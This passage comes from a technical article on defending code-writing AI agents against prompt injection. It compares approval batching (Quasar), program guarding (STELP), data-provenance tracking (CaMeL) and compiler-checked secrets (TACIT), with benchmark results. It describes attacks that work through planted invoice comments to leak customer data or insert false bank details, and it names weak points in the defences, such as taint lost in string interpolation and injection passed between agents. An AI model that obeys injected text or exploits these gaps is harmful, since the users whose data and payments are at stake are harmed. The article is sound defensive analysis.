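    if inv["number"] in sent or len(subject + body) > 300:
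        raise PermissionError("Already sent, or too long")
    sent.add(inv["number"])
    mail_server.send(to, subject, body)
```

A steered program can no longer send the records in bulk. But if the attacker's own invoice is late, the program can still put up to 300 characters of other customers' data in the attacker's reminder and false bank details in the other 11 reminders. To prevent this, the host would have to write the text itself.

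A rule this narrow suits an agent with one job. A general assistant sends many kinds of email to people its developer has never heard of, so its host must either ask a person or consider where the data in each call came from.

### What approval by a person costs

A loop that sends 300 emails produces 300 requests for approval, and people soon stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, but someone who approves nearly everything may well approve an attack too.

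In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured how many approvals different agent designs need. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office apps, which can also plant injections in the data. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential call needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. It needed 32 when the host tracked where data came from and asked only about calls that broke its policy, and 19 when the host also hid untrusted text from the planning model. Completion rates were similar in all three designs.

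Their own agent can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data, after which the host treats it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the person has to notice anything hostile in the email before the agent acts on it. Endorsing 200 invoice records without reading every comment would give any comment an attacker had planted there the same standing as the user's request.

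### Quasar: collecting calls before asking

Another way to ask less often is to collect many calls into one request. *QUASAR* (Mell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a programming language designed for code actions. The language separates internal code, such as loops and arithmetic, from external calls, which affect the world or consult other software.

Quasar runs a program by rewriting it. If the program loops over a list whose contents are known, Quasar replaces the loop with one copy of its body for each item. If the condition of an if-statement is known, Quasar keeps only the branch that applies. These steps have no outside effects, so Quasar can take them in any order without asking for approval. An external call is ready once all its arguments are known, even if earlier lines are still waiting for results.

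In the invoice task, only list_invoices is ready at the start, so Quasar asks the user to approve that one call. When the records arrive, it expands the loop and finds the late invoices. All 12 emails are then ready, and Quasar can show them in a single approval request with their real addresses and text, then send them in parallel once the user approves. A Python program that stopped at each tool call would need 13 approvals, while Quasar needs two (assuming that date calculations need no approval).

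Models have not been trained on Quasar code, so they write a restricted form of Python, which a compiler translates into Quasar. Programs in restricted Python gave the correct result in 63.4% of AgentDojo tasks, slightly below the 64.5% for unrestricted Python. Their success rate rose to 67.7% when the compiler returned its error messages to the model.

Mell and colleagues measured the savings on three benchmarks:

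| | Questions about photos (GQA) | AgentDojo | Research across about 100 documents (BrowseComp-Plus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in approval requests | 26% | 26% | 97% |
| Tasks in which batching helped | 50% | 57% | Not reported |
| Reduction in running time | 18% | 27% | 93% |
| Tasks with calls to run in parallel | 49% | 38% | Not reported |

The research tasks gained most because their programs make many similar calls to another model. For GQA and AgentDojo, Mell and colleagues compared running times by replaying recorded tool calls, and they included every program that ran, even if its answer was wrong. The figures therefore measure the time saved by the scheduling, not how much faster a whole agent becomes.

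They didn't test whether people make better decisions when they approve calls in batches, and they report no attacks on the approval system. A user may review a single request to send 300 emails no more carefully than 300 separate requests. In their design, rejecting a batch also ends the program, so a user who objects to one email also stops the rest of the batch. Running calls out of order is also risky. A program that backs up an archive and then deletes it would presumably need to declare that the deletion depends on the backup, since neither call uses the other's result.

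### STELP: adding guards to the program

*STELP* automates more of the checking. Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) developed it at the bank Capital One for software that has to run generated code without a human reviewer.

STELP parses the program into a syntax tree and checks it against a configuration that lists the permitted statement types, packages, built-in functions and tools. It then converts the program into a guarded version with the same logic and runs that version one statement at a time. Each tool call goes through a proxy, which runs the tool in isolation, with time limits and automatic retries. If STELP blocks something, another model turns the error into advice for the model that wrote the program.

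Some checks happen only when execution reaches the offending line. In one of the paper's examples, a program makes two legitimate tool calls and then tries to open a network connection. STELP blocks the connection, but by then the program has already written to a database. A developer would need a way to undo the partly finished work.

To test STELP's safety, Shinde and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B insert faults into 164 harmless programs from a standard coding benchmark, which produced 470 unsafe programs after human review. STELP blocked all 470 and correctly ran 98.1% of the harmless ones. CodeShield, a Meta tool that scans for known dangerous patterns, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the harmless ones. STELP's median delay was 0.19 milliseconds, and its longest was 520 milliseconds.

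These results are weak evidence about determined attackers, because none took part. The faults were mostly obvious, such as an endless loop, a call to eval or an attempt to open the system's password file. Some, such as writing past the end of a list, merely cause an error in Python. Shinde and colleagues also wrote the configuration by hand to permit what the harmless programs in the same test needed and little else. Almost any added call to an unlisted function would then fail, which makes a perfect score much easier.

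An attacker would look for a path through permitted operations. STELP walks through a syntax tree and runs each step in Python, much as LocalPythonExecutor does, and the tests include nothing like the attacks that defeated that interpreter. STELP is therefore safest when treated as protection against a model's mistakes and run inside a sandbox. Shinde and colleagues also recommend several layers of defence.

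The reported tool controls also check which tool a program calls and whether the arguments are valid. A call that sends an email with 200 invoice records in its body passes the validity check.

### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

The host can recognise that email as a leak only if it has a record that the text came from other customers' invoices. CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), records where every value in a program came from. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's three parts.

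A planning model writes the whole program from the user's request and the tool descriptions before the agent reads any data, and it never receives what the tools return. A quarantined model processes untrusted text when the program calls it, but has no tools and can only return a value. A custom interpreter runs the program, records the origin of each value and applies the developer's policies before each tool call.

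Suppose the user asks the agent to remind late customers but skip anyone who has disputed the bill. The planner could write:

```python
for inv in list_invoices():
    days = (date.today() - date.fromisoformat(inv["due_date"])).days
    if days > 30:
        disputed = ask_quarantined_model(
            "Does this comment dispute the bill?",
            inv["comment"], answer_type=bool)
        if not disputed:
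            send_email(to=inv["email"],
                       subject=f"Invoice {inv['number']} is overdue",
                       body=f"Invoice {inv['number']} is {days} days late.")
```

The hostile comment now reaches only the quarantined model. That model may well follow the comment's instructions, but it can only answer true or false, so the attacker can at most trigger or suppress the reminder for that one invoice. The comment can't add a call that reads passwords or emails the archive, because the program contains no such call and the planner, which never sees the comment, won't write a new program in response to it.

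This separation protects the program's control flow, meaning which tools it calls and in what order. Untrusted data can still affect the arguments of those calls. If the program gave the quarantined model all 200 records at once and had it write the emails too, the attacker's comment could make the model copy other customers' records into the reminder sent to the attacker.

Policies on data are meant to catch this. In the version that Kolluri and colleagues describe, each value x has a set of permitted readers, R(x). A value z computed from x and y may go only to people who may read both:

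R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

The policy allows an email only if every recipient is permitted to read the data in its body. If the developer labels each invoice as readable by the company and the customer who owes it, a reminder built from one invoice may go to that customer. Only the company may read text computed from all 200 invoices, since no customer may read every invoice, so the interpreter refuses to send that text to any customer. The rule applies regardless of the text's length or whether it looks suspicious.

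A policy can also require that an argument come from a trusted source, but the labels for trust can easily be too coarse. If the developer marks everything from list_invoices as untrusted because of the comments, a rule that requires trusted addresses will block all 12 reminders. The developer has to label the address and the comment separately, or a person has to approve the emails.

#### Results with and without CaMeL

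Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent delegates work to several specialised agents. They tested five models without CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent, and with an extension called multi-CaMeL that also protects messages between agents. They set no data policies, so the results measure only the benefit of separating planning from data. Each figure is the share of 949 attacks that succeeded:

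| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The strongest models already resist nearly all the attacks in this benchmark, so it can't show how much CaMeL adds for them. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that in a large public competition, attackers who adapted to the models found successful injections against every frontier model tested.

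For a single agent, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with its policies off and on:

| | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Tasks completed, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Successful attacks, policies off | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
| Successful attacks, policies on | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |

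The policies stopped the last few attacks but also prevented nearly half of the legitimate work. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In the original results, as quoted in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL with OpenAI's o4-mini completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks, depending on the app, and one attack in 963 succeeded. Few attacks succeeded in any of these tests, but the amount of useful work completed depended heavily on the model, the policies and the set-up.

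#### Costs and limits

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent on the median AgentDojo task. Programmatic tool calling saved tokens by keeping data away from the model, but CaMeL's extra work outweighs any such saving.

The more serious drawback is that CaMeL's planner works without seeing the data. An ordinary code agent can print one invoice to learn the field names, but CaMeL's planner can't, so the developer has to document the format of every result. If a result shows that the task needs another step, the program can take that step only if the planner included it in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of CaMeL's failed tasks to this. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average,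 but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Better planners therefore seem to reduce the loss but not eliminate it.

CaMeL's interpreter also has gaps. Garby and colleagues found that when a program inserts an untrusted value into a string, the interpreter treats the result as trusted. Programs often do this, and the reminder program does it in both the subject and the body. The interpreter also fails to account for code that doesn't run. If a program changes a public variable only when a secret balance is low, and the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label even though its value reveals something about the balance. An attacker who can't write the program could exploit this only if the planner happened to produce such code, so the string gap looks more likely to matter in practice.

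Error messages are also a weak point. When a program fails, CaMeL lets the planner try again, which sends information from the failed run back to the model that was supposed to be isolated from it. CaMeL censors these messages, but Garby and colleagues note that this has no formal guarantee. Their own agent develops its program on artificial data until it works, and only then runs it on the real data.

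Dividing work among several agents can undo the protection altogether. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one CaMeL agent read job applications from a database and another sent messages. A coordinating agent put a summary of the applications into its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole instruction as trusted, including an injected request to email the data to an outsider, and added the email to its program. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by passing instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

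Systems of this kind cannot stop some attacks. If a user asks the agent to make the payment described in a file, and an attacker has altered the file, the payment follows the user's request exactly. Blocking the payment because its details came from a file would also block it when the file had not been altered.

### Can code be the safer format?

CaMeL uses code to make agents more secure, although code is usually considered riskier than structured calls. An agent that makes structured calls typically chooses each one after reading the previous result, so hostile text in one result can influence every later choice. A program can set out the whole task before the agent reads any hostile text, which lets the host inspect the program before an attacker can influence it.

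Garby and colleagues examined all 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tests. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call or file that a program written for the user's task would not normally include, so fixing the program in advance was generally enough to stop the attack. In the other 47, the program already contained the calls the attacker needed, so only checks on the data could help.

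The argument holds only if the planner finishes the program before receiving any untrusted data, and if no printed result or error message later passes such data to the planner. The program must also be specific. When a task told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, CaMeL's planner sometimes wrote a loop that could call whichever tool the file named. Although that program was fixed in advance and visible to the host, it let the file's author choose the actions.

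The language must also be small enough for the interpreter to track every value. CaMeL supports only part of Python, without features such as functions defined by the program. In full Python, tracking could fail at each indirect route between objects. Finally, the program must still be confined so that every effect passes through a checked call.

Even then, the host still has to check the values at each call, because the program's text doesn't contain them.

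An agent can separate planning from data without using code. FIDES, the system on which Kolluri and colleagues built their agent, lets the model choose tools one at a time but stores untrusted results in variables that the model can pass on without reading. If the model reads one, the system restricts what it may do afterwards. *SPA* (2026) uses a plan with loops and conditions that a simple interpreter follows exactly. A program also lets the agent plan for data that nobody has seen. A fixed list of JSON calls can't express "email every late customer" before the agent knows how many there are.

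An ordinary code agent meets none of these conditions. A smolagents CodeAgent, for example, writes each new program after reading the output of the last. If the first program prints a comment written by an attacker, the attacker can influence the second program, and inspecting the first doesn't help the host control the second.

Odersky and colleagues show that an agent can safely keep writing new programs if something checks each one. Their system, TACIT, requires the agent to write in Scala, whose compiler can verify which resources code uses. TACIT puts secret files in a sealed container. A program can compute with the contents, but the compiler rejects any code that would print them, write them to an ordinary file or send them over the network. In 131 trials with the model MiniMax M2.5, secrets leaked 11 times without the container and never with it. On the airline and retail tasks of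 τ²-bench, all three models tested did slightly better with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On software repairs from SWE-bench, the one model tested did slightly worse with TACIT.

TACIT lacks the protection of a fixed plan, so its security depends on the compiler's checks and on the developer marking the right files as secret. The compiler can't check other software that the program starts, so Odersky and colleagues advise permitting only specific, safe commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical. This advice matters most for coding agents that have to run a project's own build tools.
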